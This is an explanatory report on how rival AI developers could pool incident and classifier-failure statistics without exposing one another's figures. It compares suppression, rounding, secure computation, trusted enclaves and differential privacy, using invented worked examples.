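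The collector may not control the other table. In an example from the paper on employment and wages, Pennsylvania releases extra data on its own businesses, which could expose figures for businesses in New York when combined with the national tables. If several American states published totals of AI incidents, each covering a slightly different group of developers, readers could compare them in the same way. The paper adds that this danger already keeps the federal agency from publishing new statistics, because nobody can predict how they would affect the protection of the old ones.

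Raising the minimum number of contributors protects them less reliably than it seems to. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, argues that three is the only minimum with an objective basis, and that ten is popular because others use it. For any table, there is another that would expose single records if a reader subtracted one from the other. To rule this out, an agency would have to know every table that anyone had produced or would produce from the same data.

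Ritchie also simulated tables of 500 people and compared their row totals, a kind of differencing. With a minimum of 3 people per cell, this exposed no hidden figure in 22% of the runs. That share fell to 11% with a minimum of 10 and rose to 42% with a minimum of 30. A higher minimum hides more figures, but if it hides only one in a row, a reader can recover that figure by subtraction. A minimum of 30 also hid at least half the cells in nearly three-quarters of the runs. A scheme with six developers couldn't use such a high minimum, because any minimum above six would stop it from publishing anything.

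### Zeros and their opposites

A total of zero can pass all three tests and still reveal each developer's exact figure. Suppose the collector divides the developers into the three that filed the most reports (A, B and C) and the three that filed the fewest (D, E and F). The first group reported eight classifier failures and the second reported none. The zero covers three developers and none of them dominates it, but publishing it reveals that D, E and F each reported no failures. Readers might infer that these developers are careful, that they didn't retrain their classifiers or that they don't look for such faults.

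The zero also makes the contributor attack more precise. A now knows that the six failures other than its own belong to B and C. If A and B pool their figures, they can work out that C had exactly five and no longer need to guess from release notes.

Zeros are less of a problem in most surveys. If nobody in a 1% sample has a characteristic, people outside the sample may still have it. But the collector's figures cover every report filed, so a zero means that a developer filed none.

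A high figure can be just as revealing. If the collector announced that five of the six developers had tested mixed-language requests, readers would learn that one had not, and C would be the obvious suspect because its system card lists no such test. Ritchie notes that people who check tables before release can miss this problem when a table shows only a percentage and the number of cases behind it.

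### Rounding and broader categories

For tables of counts, the Government Analysis Function prefers rounding to suppression. In controlled rounding to base 5, software changes each figure to a nearby multiple of five while ensuring that the rows and columns still add up. The totals of 39 and 40 would probably both become 40, so a reader who subtracted them would learn nothing about F.

The eight classifier failures might become ten. A reader who saw ten would know only that the true number was probably between 6 and 14, and A could conclude only that the others had between 4 and 12. But the published 40 could also stand for anything from 36 to 44. The share of reports caused by changes in training data could be anywhere from 14% to 39%, a wide range for anyone deciding whether the problem deserves attention.

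In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to prefer coarsening, which includes rounding and merging categories, and to suppress figures only as a last resort. The order rules out adding random noise, the idea behind differential privacy. The Census Bureau had used such noise in recent years, including after the 2020 Census, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

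The department says its main aim is accuracy. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users disagrees that the order will achieve this. It argues that rounding is often less accurate than newer methods and that small communities will lose the most. It also expects disruption to County Business Patterns, a source of local business data. The association speaks for people who want detailed data, but it is hard to dispute that broad categories hide small groups, and every group in a scheme with six developers is small.

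### What a total can tell a policymaker or an engineer

Rare and severe failures are the most likely to be missing from the published tables. A new kind of fault begins at one developer, so any figure for it has only one contributor and fails every test for publication. The collector can withhold the figure or merge it into a category such as "other classifier failures", where a dangerous near miss counts the same as a trivial flaw. With a minimum of three contributors, a separate figure could appear only after two more developers had reported the fault. Warning those two developers would have been more useful than publishing the eventual statistic. Aviation's reporting system avoids this delay by issuing urgent alerts individually.

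Totals are more useful to a policymaker. If 8 of 40 reports trace to changes in training data, a regulator might ask developers to repeat their safety tests after every retraining. The regulator doesn't need to know which developers had the failures or where their filters ran. A yearly total, such as the one California's law requires, could also include more contributors. If D, E and F each had a classifier failure later in the year, the number of contributors would rise from three to six.

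Even policymakers should be careful about inferring trends from small totals. Suppose the number of classifier failures rose from 8 in one quarter to 12 in the next. If each of the 20 failures was equally likely to fall in either quarter, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. The number might also rise because developers started looking harder or became more willing to report. Rounding the totals would make such changes even harder to interpret.

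An engineer at D learns much less from the same figures, which don't include the misplaced filter. A yearly total may also be published months after C found the fault.

The tests also do nothing to protect C from the collector itself, which needs every developer's figure to run them.

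## Secure computation: combining reports without showing them

Secure computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another or to a collector, so developers don't have to trust a collector with their figures.

The six developers could use secure computation to add up their classifier failures or to find out whether two of them have logged the same flaw. Cryptography can do both with little computation. The developers could also have a language model sort reports that nobody outside the company will read, but this usually requires special hardware because running a language model on encrypted text takes far more computation.

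### Adding up secret numbers

In secret sharing, each developer splits its number into random-looking pieces, keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other developers. In an invented example, six developers want to total their classifier failures, which are 2, 1, 5, 0, 0 and 0. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 305 counts as 5.

Developer C has five failures. It draws five numbers at random and chooses a sixth so that all six add up to a number ending in 05. It keeps one of these pieces and sends the rest to the other developers over private channels. Each row of the table shows how one developer split its count, and each column shows the pieces one developer holds after the exchange.

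| Count to split (invented) | A holds | B holds | C holds | D holds | E holds | F holds | Sum of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 | 17 | 64 | 38 | 91 | 5 | 87 | 302 |
| B: 1 | 72 | 13 | 49 | 26 | 80 | 61 | 301 |
| C: 5 | 33 | 90 | 8 | 57 | 44 | 73 | 305 |
| D: 0 | 58 | 21 | 76 | 3 | 67 | 75 | 300 |
| E: 0 | 95 | 42 | 11 | 88 | 30 | 34 | 300 |
| F: 0 | 6 | 79 | 52 | 19 | 98 | 46 | 300 |
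| Last two digits of column sum | 81 | 09 | 34 | 84 | 24 | 76 | |

Each developer adds up its own column and announces the last two digits. The six announcements add up to 308, and the last two digits of that sum give the correct total, 8. B has seen only one of C's pieces, the number 90, and C was equally likely to send 90 whatever its count was.

Developers who collude learn no more than they could work out from the published total and their own counts. If A, B, D and E pool everything they hold, they can subtract their own three failures from the published eight and find that C and F had five between them, but not how many each had. If F joins them, they know C's count exactly, and no cryptography can prevent this as long as the group publishes the total.

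*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed a similar method for banks, which also rely on trade secrecy. Every pair of banks swaps random numbers. Each bank adds the numbers it received to its own figure, subtracts the ones it gave out and announces the result. The random numbers cancel when the results are added up. The method would run extremely fast even with several thousand participants, but the proof assumes that everyone follows the steps.

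The total is lost if F goes offline before announcing its 76. A version devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir can tolerate missing pieces. It relies on three points determining a parabola. C draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and gives each developer a different point on it. Any three developers can reconstruct the curve and read off the 5, while two learn nothing. However, three colluding developers can now recover C's exact count, whereas the simpler method would have given them only a joint total for the other three.

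### Counting contributors without seeing them

Secret sharing can also run one of the tests that statistical agencies apply to their tables, the minimum number of contributors. Veugen, Spini and Muller (2025), in *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs*, designed a protocol for organisations that want to know how often their peers have seen a particular cyber threat. It reveals the total only if enough of them have seen it:

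1. Each participant writes its count in binary (5 becomes 101) and splits every digit into Shamir's shares.
2. The participants jointly check that each shared digit really is a 0 or a 1, without learning which.
3. They compute how many of the counts are above zero and reveal that number.
4. If it is below the agreed minimum, the protocol stops. Otherwise they reveal the total.

The developers in the example would get their total of eight if the minimum were three, but nothing if it were five.

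Letting each developer declare whether it has anything to report would be simpler, but D could then declare a contribution, enter a zero and push the group over the minimum without changing the total. Working from the digits prevents this, although D could still enter a false 1 and subtract it from the result. Veugen and colleagues point out that no protocol can stop people from entering false numbers.

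The participants learn the number of contributors even when the protocol stops, and that number can be informative. If C alone had classifier failures, C would learn that none of its competitors had reported any. The design also needs an honest majority, so with six developers, any three who collude could read everyone's inputs.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. With 20 participants the protocol produced about three totals a second, and the researchers estimate that 100 participants could compute 10,000 overnight. They simulated all the participants on one computer, so a real network would add some delay, but six developers with a few dozen categories would hardly notice it. The design allows other conditions for releasing a total, so a scheme might be able to include the p% rule too.

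### Calculating with locked numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Some versions use the rule that multiplying powers adds their exponents. If the developers encode their counts as 2², 2¹, 2⁵, 2⁰, 2⁰ and 2⁰, the product is 2⁸, and the exponent is the total. Each developer disguises its encoded count by multiplying it by a random factor that only the key holder can remove. A server can then multiply the six disguised numbers to get a disguised 2⁸ without learning any of the counts.

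Whoever holds the key could decrypt C's count as easily as the total, so in threshold homomorphic encryption the developers split the key among them. If decryption needs all six parts, the other five developers can't read C's count even with the server's help, because C can refuse to decrypt anything except the total. But losing one part then blocks the result for everyone. If any four parts are enough, decryption still works if two developers are absent, but four who collude can read the other two developers' counts.

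According to Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity*, 2022), homomorphic encryption needs more computation, while protocols in which the parties exchange shares need more communication and usually support only three or four parties. The performance of Veugen and colleagues' protocol suggests that simple sums can involve more. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues combine the two techniques so that organisations can also train a shared model for detecting attacks while keeping their records on their own computers.

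### MIT's trial with real companies

The closest precedent for an AI scheme is SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), an MIT platform that de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) describe in *SCRAM*. It combines homomorphic encryption with a key that the participants share. The companies that joined had much the same worry as AI developers. Firms that report cyberattacks often leave out the details for fear of showing competitors how they handle security, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*.

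The participating firms averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. Each recorded which measures it had adopted from a standard list of 171 security measures, what cyberattacks had cost it over two years, and which measures had failed in each attack. Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) reports that the computation covered adoption rates at six firms and losses from 49 incidents. MIT News reports seven firms and 50 incidents. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues mention that one firm had formatted its data wrongly, which may explain the difference.

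Staff entered the data by hand on computers with no network connection. A central server then added up the encrypted entries and returned an encrypted result. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, every participant then had to apply its own key before anyone could see the result, and each agreed to unlock nothing else.

Three kinds of failure had caused the largest losses, each more than $1 million in total:

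- failing to stop malware
- letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports, the numbered channels by which computers exchange data
- managing security logs poorly

Every firm said it already blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through those ports still caused heavy losses. A company on its own might have blamed such an attack on bad luck, but seeing the same pattern at its peers gave it a reason to check whether its defence worked.

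The finding that every firm said it blocked the ports also reveals each firm's answer. That answer reflected well on the firms, but if six AI developers computed how many of them tested mixed-language requests and the total was zero, readers would likewise know that each had answered no.

The data included fewer than one incident for every three measures on the list, so one or two large losses could have determined the ranking. The trial also took a lot of effort, because staff from the firms had to help design the questions and collect the answers internally. Many other companies wanted to see the first results before they would contribute.

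MIT later ran larger rounds. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) includes results from a SCRAM survey with 84 respondents. For *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues collected data from 25 firms in one industry and used the totals to estimate how much weak defences cost. The expected cost of a successful attack was about $145,000 for a firm with average defences and about $779,000 for one whose defences were 30% below average. Each firm could compare itself with the others privately, using only its own figures and the published averages.

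The larger round also showed that data nobody can see is awkward to analyse. The results did not show clearly how many incidents fell into each band of losses, so the researchers assumed that 75% were small and 25% large, as they had seen in other industries. The firms were surprised that total losses were so low, and several suspected that mainly well-defended companies had joined. With ordinary data, a researcher could have checked the individual records.

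### What the answer gives away

SCRAM's creators recognised that, in a small sample, the result might reveal the size of a single loss. Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, uses a linear program to show a broader problem, that the platform's outputs can reveal sensitive information about individual participants.

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value that an unknown can take while satisfying a set of equations and limits. An attacker can treat each company's secret figure as an unknown and each published total as an equation. If the largest and smallest possible values for one company are close together, the attacker has nearly recovered its figure.

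The same reasoning can be applied by hand to the six developers. Suppose they compute four totals securely and publish them all. The table shows what an outsider can infer, after each total is published, about the largest number of classifier failures at any one developer.

| Total published (invented) | Possible values of the largest count |
|---|---|
| The developers had 8 failures altogether | 2 to 8 |
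| 3 developers had at least one failure | 3 to 6 |
| 1 developer had three or more | 4 to 6 |
| 1 developer had exactly one | 5 |

After the fourth total, the only possible counts are 5, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The outsider still has to work out which developer had the five failures, but C's release notes might be enough for that. A already knows that the 2 is its own, so it has one fewer developer to match to a count.

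Magrefty's attack doesn't break the encryption. Secure computation prevents participants from learning anything about one another's inputs beyond what the result reveals, but it doesn't limit how much the result reveals. A scheme with flawless cryptography could still publish totals from which anyone can reconstruct C's count.

The more totals a scheme publishes, the more equations an attacker has. The round with 25 firms produced 161 sums, averages and counts. In the invented example, a three-contributor minimum would have blocked the last two totals, since each describes a single developer. The largest count could then have been anything from three to six. But the developers would have to build a check for this minimum into the computation, because no editor sees the figures. To prevent differencing, they would also have to refuse to run the same sum again with one member missing. The thesis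 also proposes ways of blurring the answers, designed for small groups.

### Numbers that nobody can inspect

If an employee at B types 90 instead of 1, the total comes out as 97. The developers will suspect a mistake but can't tell whose it is without asking everyone to check. If the employee types 3, nobody will suspect anything.

Software can catch some of these errors. SCRAM's later rounds checked each file before accepting it. In Veugen and colleagues' protocol, limiting each count to four binary digits would rule out any number above 15. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues avoid manual entry by taking the figures automatically from a threat database with a common format. None of these measures can detect a number that is plausible but false.

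Abbe and colleagues argue that secrecy encourages honesty, because a company whose figure stays hidden has little to gain from falsifying it. They would still rely on regulators for penalties and spot checks. The argument is reasonably convincing when the motive for lying is to look good, but developers might have other motives. If a regulator were considering new rules on retraining, all six would benefit from a lower total, and each could understate its own figure with no risk of the others noticing.

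An honest developer can also put a report in the wrong category. Secure sums work on numbers, so somebody at each company has to sort the written reports into categories before the computation starts. C might file its mixed-language fault under "change in training data", "wrong order of data preparation" or "missing test". If B has the same fault and chooses a different heading, the fault will appear in the totals as two unrelated problems. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot to clear up such a doubt, but people running a server that handles only encrypted counts can't see the reports, so they wouldn't know what to ask.

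SCRAM could use a well-established list of security measures. Gekker and colleagues say that nearly all the other work they propose on information sharing depends on a clear taxonomy of AI security incidents. The developers would have to agree on a taxonomy before cryptography could help them, and revise it whenever a new kind of fault appeared.

### Asking whether a competitor has the same flaw

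D can use private set intersection to check whether anyone else has met the particular flaw it has just found, which totals can't show. The method compares two lists and reveals only the entries on both.

Suppose C and D describe their flaws with codes from a shared catalogue. They could disguise the codes with a public formula and compare the results, but D could run the formula on every code in the catalogue and see which ones matched C's list. A common solution uses secret keys as well:

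1. C and D convert each code on their lists into a large number, h, with the same public formula.
2. C raises its numbers to a secret power, c, and D raises its own to a secret power, d. The arithmetic wraps around, like the two-digit sums above but with enormous numbers, so nobody can practically work backwards to find the power.
3. They exchange lists, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
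4. A code on both lists now gives the same number, because (h^c)^d equals (h^d)^c. All the other entries look random.

For lists of a few dozen flaws, this takes well under a second. Neither side has to trust an outsider, but each has to trust the other to enter only flaws it has found. If the catalogue has 500 codes, D can enter all 500, and the matches will reveal C's whole list. Several developers could also split the codes among themselves and pool their matches.

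The scheme could cap the number of entries, which would slow this down. It could also accept only entries that an independent assessor had certified, but then the assessor would know what was on the lists.

Near-duplicates are harder to match. One developer might log "quality filter removed mixed-language examples" and another "data cleaning dropped bilingual prompts". These describe much the same fault, but the formula turns them into different numbers. Broad codes produce more matches, but many are between unrelated faults. A protocol can instead compare descriptions by how similar their meaning is, but this takes more computation and requires a looser standard for a match. The looser standard makes guessing easier.

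A match between C and D also tells each of them that the other has the flaw. If they would rather not know, all six developers could enter 1 if they had seen the flaw and 0 if not, then add up the answers with secret sharing. D would learn that one of the other five had seen it, but not which.

Private matching is most useful when two companies have found the same flaw and one has already fixed it, because they can then decide to talk. It doesn't help company E, which may have the same misplaced filter but has no entry to match because it hasn't found the problem.

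### Running a language model inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area in which a processor encrypts the data it is using. Even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read that data. The processor also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. C can check the attestation and then encrypt its report so that only the approved program can open it.

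The program can be a language model, so the developers wouldn't have to turn their reports into numbers first. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a system of this kind that Google uses to learn what people do with Recorder, an app that transcribes speech:

1. The phones of users who have agreed to take part encrypt some of their transcripts and specify which processing steps may open them.
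2. A key service, which runs in an enclave of its own, releases the keys only to those steps.
3. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
4. The program counts the transcripts in each category, adds random noise and releases only the noisy counts to Google.

Google has published the code so outsiders can confirm what happens to the transcripts. Slides from a USENIX conference in June 2026 give the example of a dictated note containing a phone number and a street address. Only the note's category goes into the counts, and a rare category, "alien encounter", is left out of the output.

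A collector of AI reports could use an enclave to count how many of the 40 reports describe a data-preparation step that removed examples the classifier needed. One model would apply the same standard to every report, so B and C could no longer file the same fault under different headings. The collector could also ask a new question months later without having the developers re-sort their reports.

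The drawback is that nobody could read the reports to check whether the model had classified them correctly. The collector could test the model beforehand on made-up reports with known answers. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a second model inside the enclave could grade the app's summaries, and a reporting scheme might check the model's categories in the same way. The scheme would also conceal a new fault that only one developer had found, as would any system that withholds rare categories.

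An enclave could also produce an edited version of each report. This would be riskier, because the collector couldn't compare the edited version with the original to catch invented facts or an altered cause. C would have to approve the text before it left the enclave.

Enclaves need modest computing power compared with the cryptographic methods, and developers have little data to prepare. But the developers need experts to inspect the program, and they have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues decided against enclaves partly because researchers keep finding new weaknesses in them, and hardware flaws are harder and more expensive to fix than software flaws. All the raw data also goes to one place, so an attacker could get every report at once if the protection fails.

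### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use a small device that sits between a computer's memory and its motherboard. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail affects the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, while the other two worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail is cheap and takes about three minutes, but the attacker must also control the operating system.

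The weakness is that when these processors encrypt memory, the same data produces the same encrypted text each time. An attacker who watches the traffic can therefore build a dictionary of what the encrypted text means. TEE.fail used this to extract secret signing keys, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reports that it could also undermine the attestations of Nvidia's graphics processors. If an attacker can forge an attestation, C may believe it is sending its report to a protected program when it is sending it to an ordinary computer.

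Intel (2025) replied that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and said it had no plans to provide a fix. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

Physical access is a serious obstacle for an outside analyst or a hacker in another country, but much less of one for a competitor that owns the building. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all took part in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing pilot, also run some of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, so an enclave rented in the usual way could easily be on a rival's premises. The developers would do better to choose a host with no stake in AI development and to control who enters the room. They would still have to trust the host not to tamper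 with the machine, but this takes less trust than giving a collector the reports themselves, because fitting a device in a guarded room is harder to hide than copying a file.

### Whether AI developers would use it

Google's Recorder system shows that an AI developer can run this technology on a real product, but it analyses data from the company's own users. Rival developers would also have to agree with one another on the questions, categories, program and host. Gekker and colleagues regard the lack of institutions and technical systems for protected sharing as a bigger problem than a lack of awareness. Some of the expertise may develop for other reasons, because the experts they consulted ranked protected hardware for AI models, code and data fourth in importance among all AI security priorities.

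With 40 reports a quarter, a single trusted collector would be cheaper. The collector could also read the reports, question the developers and send out a warning about the misplaced filter, none of which is possible with only a secure total. Secure computation makes most sense for figures that developers refuse to give to any collector, such as how many of their safety tests they skipped before a release.

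## Differential privacy: adding noise to what is published

Secure computation hides the developers' figures, but a reader may still be able to work out C's count from a few exact answers. With differential privacy, the collector adds a random number to a total before publishing it, so readers can't tell whether the total is slightly high because of one developer's data or by chance.

Cryptographers introduced differential privacy in 2006. According to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), the protection holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the method works. A collector that uses it can therefore publish its formula and needs to hide only the random numbers, whereas statistical agencies try to keep the settings of their dominance and p% rules secret.

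### The definition

Imagine two collections of reports, x and x′, that are identical except that one unit is missing from one of them. The unit may be a single report or everything that one developer filed. A method M for producing a published result satisfies ε-differential privacy if the following holds for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

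A result can be at most e^ε times as likely with one collection as with the other. The rule also applies with x and x′ swapped, so one unit's presence can't make any result much more or less likely. If ε were 0, the two probabilities would be equal and the published figure could not depend on the data.

At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If an analyst is initially 50% sure that C's mixed-language report is among the 40, no total the collector publishes would justify being more than 73% sure or less than 27% sure.

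Some methods meet a looser version of the definition, which adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side. If δ is 0.00001, the method may, roughly speaking, break the e^ε limit once in 100,000 times.

### Laplace noise

The best-known way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism. It draws the noise from a distribution that peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density for noise of size z is:

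p(z) = (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that adding or removing one unit could change the result. The noise's standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is √2 times b.

One report can change the count of classifier failures by at most 1, so at ε = 1, b is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. Suppose the collector publishes 9. If C's mixed-language report is included, the true count is 8 and the noise was 1. Without that report, the true count is 7 and the noise was 2. Noise of 1 is e^(−1)/e^(−2), or about 2.7, times as likely as noise of 2, which is the largest ratio the definition permits at ε = 1.

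Laplace noise with scale b falls within 3b of zero 95% of the time, so with b = 1 a true count of 8 would usually appear as a number between 5 and 11. A regulator could still see that changes in training data are a common cause of failure.

The noise can also produce fractions and negative numbers. The collector may round them or replace negative numbers with zero without weakening the protection, because no calculation that uses only the published result can undo the noise. Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy report in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology* that the Census Bureau published two versions of its 2020 figures, one with only whole numbers of zero or more and another that kept the negative and fractional values for analysts.

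### Protecting one report or a whole developer

The noise in this example hides whether any single report is in the total. That is not enough for C, because five of the eight failures are its own. To protect C, the collector has to treat everything a developer files as one unit of privacy, which is the item whose presence or absence the noise hides.

The sensitivity is then the largest number of failures that one developer may contribute. Clark and colleagues stress that it must come from the values that could occur, not from those in the data. If the collector chose 5 because C had five failures, the amount of noise would reveal C's count. Suppose instead that the scheme's rules had always allowed each developer up to five. At ε = 1, b is 5 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, nearly the size of the count. The published figure would usually fall between −7 and 23 and would be negative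 about one time in ten.

The collector can reduce the noise by lowering the cap on contributions. A cap of 2 reduces the noise to 2.8, but it includes only two of C's five failures, so the count drops from 8 to 5. The table compares the possible caps at ε = 1. Its last column gives the typical distance between the published figure and the real total of 8, taking into account both the noise and the failures that the cap leaves out.

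| Failures counted per developer (invented) | Count before noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Up to 2 | 5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Up to 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Up to 4 | 7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Up to 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

A cap of 2 works best here, but the collector could learn that only by looking at the reports it is supposed to protect. The Census Bureau tuned its 2020 system on data from the 2010 census, but the collector in a new scheme has no earlier data and would have to guess the cap. Any cap also removes the most information about the developer with the most failures, so the problem will look smaller than it is.

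Waiting for more reports doesn't help much. If every quarter looked the same, the yearly total would be 32, but each developer could contribute up to 20, so the noise would rise to 28. Having more developers would help a lot. With 60 developers and a total of 80, the noise would still be 7.1, about 9% of the total.

Clark and colleagues found the same pattern in a worked example about companies. Each firm reports what share of its computers has the latest security update, and a trusted body publishes the average with noise at ε = 1. With 100 firms, a true average of 50% will usually appear as a figure between 47% and 53%. With ten firms, the noise is ten times as large and the range is about 20% to 80%. With six firms, the range is 0% to 100%.

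Raising ε to 10 would make the ten-firm average as precise as the average for 100 firms. But an attacker who knew nine of the firms' figures could then make a very good guess at the tenth. Clark and colleagues suggest asking whether such an attacker is realistic, since someone missing two of the 100 figures would learn almost nothing. That argument is weaker for six developers, because if A and B pool their figures and correctly guess that D, E and F had no failures, they are missing only C's.

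### How the protection wears away

A scheme could truthfully be advertised as "ε = 1" while protecting only single reports. To hide all five of C's failures, the noise has to cover five changes, each of which can multiply the probability of a result by up to e. The limit for C is therefore e⁵, or about 148, the same as if ε were 5. This is known as group privacy.

The limit can matter in practice. Suppose A and B know that the other developers had three failures in total, and want to know whether C had five or none. The collector is 148 times as likely to publish 8 if C had five failures as if it had none. If A and B had thought the two equally likely, seeing an 8 could make them more than 99% sure that C had five.

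The table shows how quickly protection weakens as ε grows. The middle column assumes that the attacker starts at 50%.

| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Most that the attacker's certainty can reach | Noise to protect one report | Noise to protect a developer with up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 14 | 71 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
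| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Publishing several results also weakens the protection, because an attacker can combine them. Under basic composition, the values of ε add up. If the scheme protects whole developers at ε = 1 in each of four quarterly releases, the yearly total is 4, and the limit on the attacker's certainty rises from 73% to 98%. To keep the yearly total at 1, the collector would have to use ε = 0.25 each quarter, which raises the noise from 7.1 to 28.

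The choice of unit also affects how much detail a table can contain. If the collector divides the 40 reports by cause, each report appears in only one row, so protecting single reports takes noise of 1.4 per row and the whole table uses a total ε of 1. But a developer's reports can be spread across several rows. Developer A filed 14 reports. If the rules allowed each developer that many, protecting a whole developer would take noise of about 20 in every row, which is larger than most of the counts would be.

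Despite these drawbacks, differential privacy lets the collector say in advance how much all its releases together could reveal about one unit, which suppression and rounding can't do. This holds however many tables an attacker compares and whatever else the attacker knows.

### Who sets ε

No mathematical rule determines which value of ε is safe. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) treats the decision as a social choice between privacy and accuracy. In practice, according to Clark and colleagues, many analysts look at how much noise a given ε would add to a statistic, then adjust ε until the noise is as high as the statistic's users can tolerate. They may hardly consider the possible harm to contributors.

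Clark and colleagues would first identify the harm a competitor could do with an estimate of C's failures, then choose enough noise to prevent it and report the resulting ε. They would also publish the amount of noise, so that nobody accuses a company because of a random number. That order seems right for AI developers, although six companies with different secrets may not agree on what counts as harm.

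Official business statistics offer limited guidance. Agencies already treat a company and its branches as one unit, but the US Department of Commerce has banned random noise, so the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis have no current value of ε for others to copy.

### Where to add the noise

In the central model, developers send their true figures to a collector, which adds noise once before publishing. This gives the most accurate result, but it doesn't protect the developers from a dishonest or hacked collector.

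In the local model, each developer adds noise before sending anything. The simplest method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) sets out a version with two coins. Applied to the question "Did you have a classifier failure this quarter?", it works like this:

1. The developer flips a coin. If it lands tails, the developer answers truthfully.
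2. If it lands heads, the developer flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

A developer that had a failure says "yes" three times in four, and one that had none says "yes" one time in four, so C can always attribute its "yes" to the coin. A "yes" is three times as likely from a developer that had a failure, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

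The collector can estimate the number of developers that had failures by doubling the number of "yes" answers and subtracting half the number of developers. In the example, three developers had failures, so the expected number of "yes" answers is three, which gives an estimate of 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. If only one developer said "yes", the estimate would be −1. The estimate has a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 1.3 for central noise with the same ε.

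Randomised response is much more accurate in large surveys. With 6,000 participants, its error would be about 67 people, or 1%, compared with 35% for six developers.

*RAPPOR* (2014), which describes a system Google has used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, points out that plain randomised response doesn't protect people who answer repeatedly. If C had failures in all four quarters and said "yes" each time, the odds that it had a failure would rise by a factor of 81. A developer could avoid this by reusing its first random answer while the truth stayed the same, but then the scheme couldn't detect changes.

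Secure computation can combine the accuracy of the central model with much of the protection of the local model. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) explain that the error from local noise grows with the number of contributions, while secure aggregation can match the central model's accuracy. The developers add up their secret counts as before but include the noise in the sum, so nobody sees the exact total.

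They also need a way to generate noise that nobody knows. *Binomal DP in MPC* (2024), a draft internet standard, describes a method in which the parties jointly create many secret random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and add them to the total. They then subtract half the number of bits, the expected number of 1s. With 200 bits, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 7.1, about what the six developers need to protect everything one developer contributes. This kind of noise meets only the looser definition with δ, so the number of bits needed depends on both ε and δ.

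Each developer could instead add a little noise of its own. Colluding developers could subtract theirs, so the remaining developers' noise would have to be enough to protect C.

Noise protects only what the system publishes. Bell-Clark and colleagues identified several side channels in their Confidential Federated Compute platform. These are indirect signals that the system gives off while it works, and an insider could in theory use them to get round the differential privacy. The team shows that differential privacy can also mitigate two of these side channels, and has already added one of those defences to its public code.

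### Alternatives for very few contributors

Asking a different question can sometimes reduce the noise. Clark and colleagues suggest replacing an average with a count, such as how many firms have updated more than half their computers. The six developers could ask how many of them had at least one classifier failure. Each developer can change that count by only one, so the noise at ε = 1 is 1.4 and no cap is needed. Even so, the true answer of 3 would usually be published as a number between 0 and 6, and readers already know the count is in that range because there are only six developers.

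Clark and colleagues consider adding extra noise only when the true answer would embarrass somebody. They object that the collector has to disclose the extra noise, which tells readers that the answer was extreme. Differential privacy avoids this problem by fixing the amount of noise before anyone looks at the data.

Two MIT theses look for better options for SCRAM, the platform on which companies pooled encrypted data about cyberattacks. *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022) studies counts that come from few contributors and whose users can tolerate little noise. It proposes "deniable privacy" as an alternative to differential privacy and concludes that deniable privacy strikes the right balance between accuracy and privacy for SCRAM.

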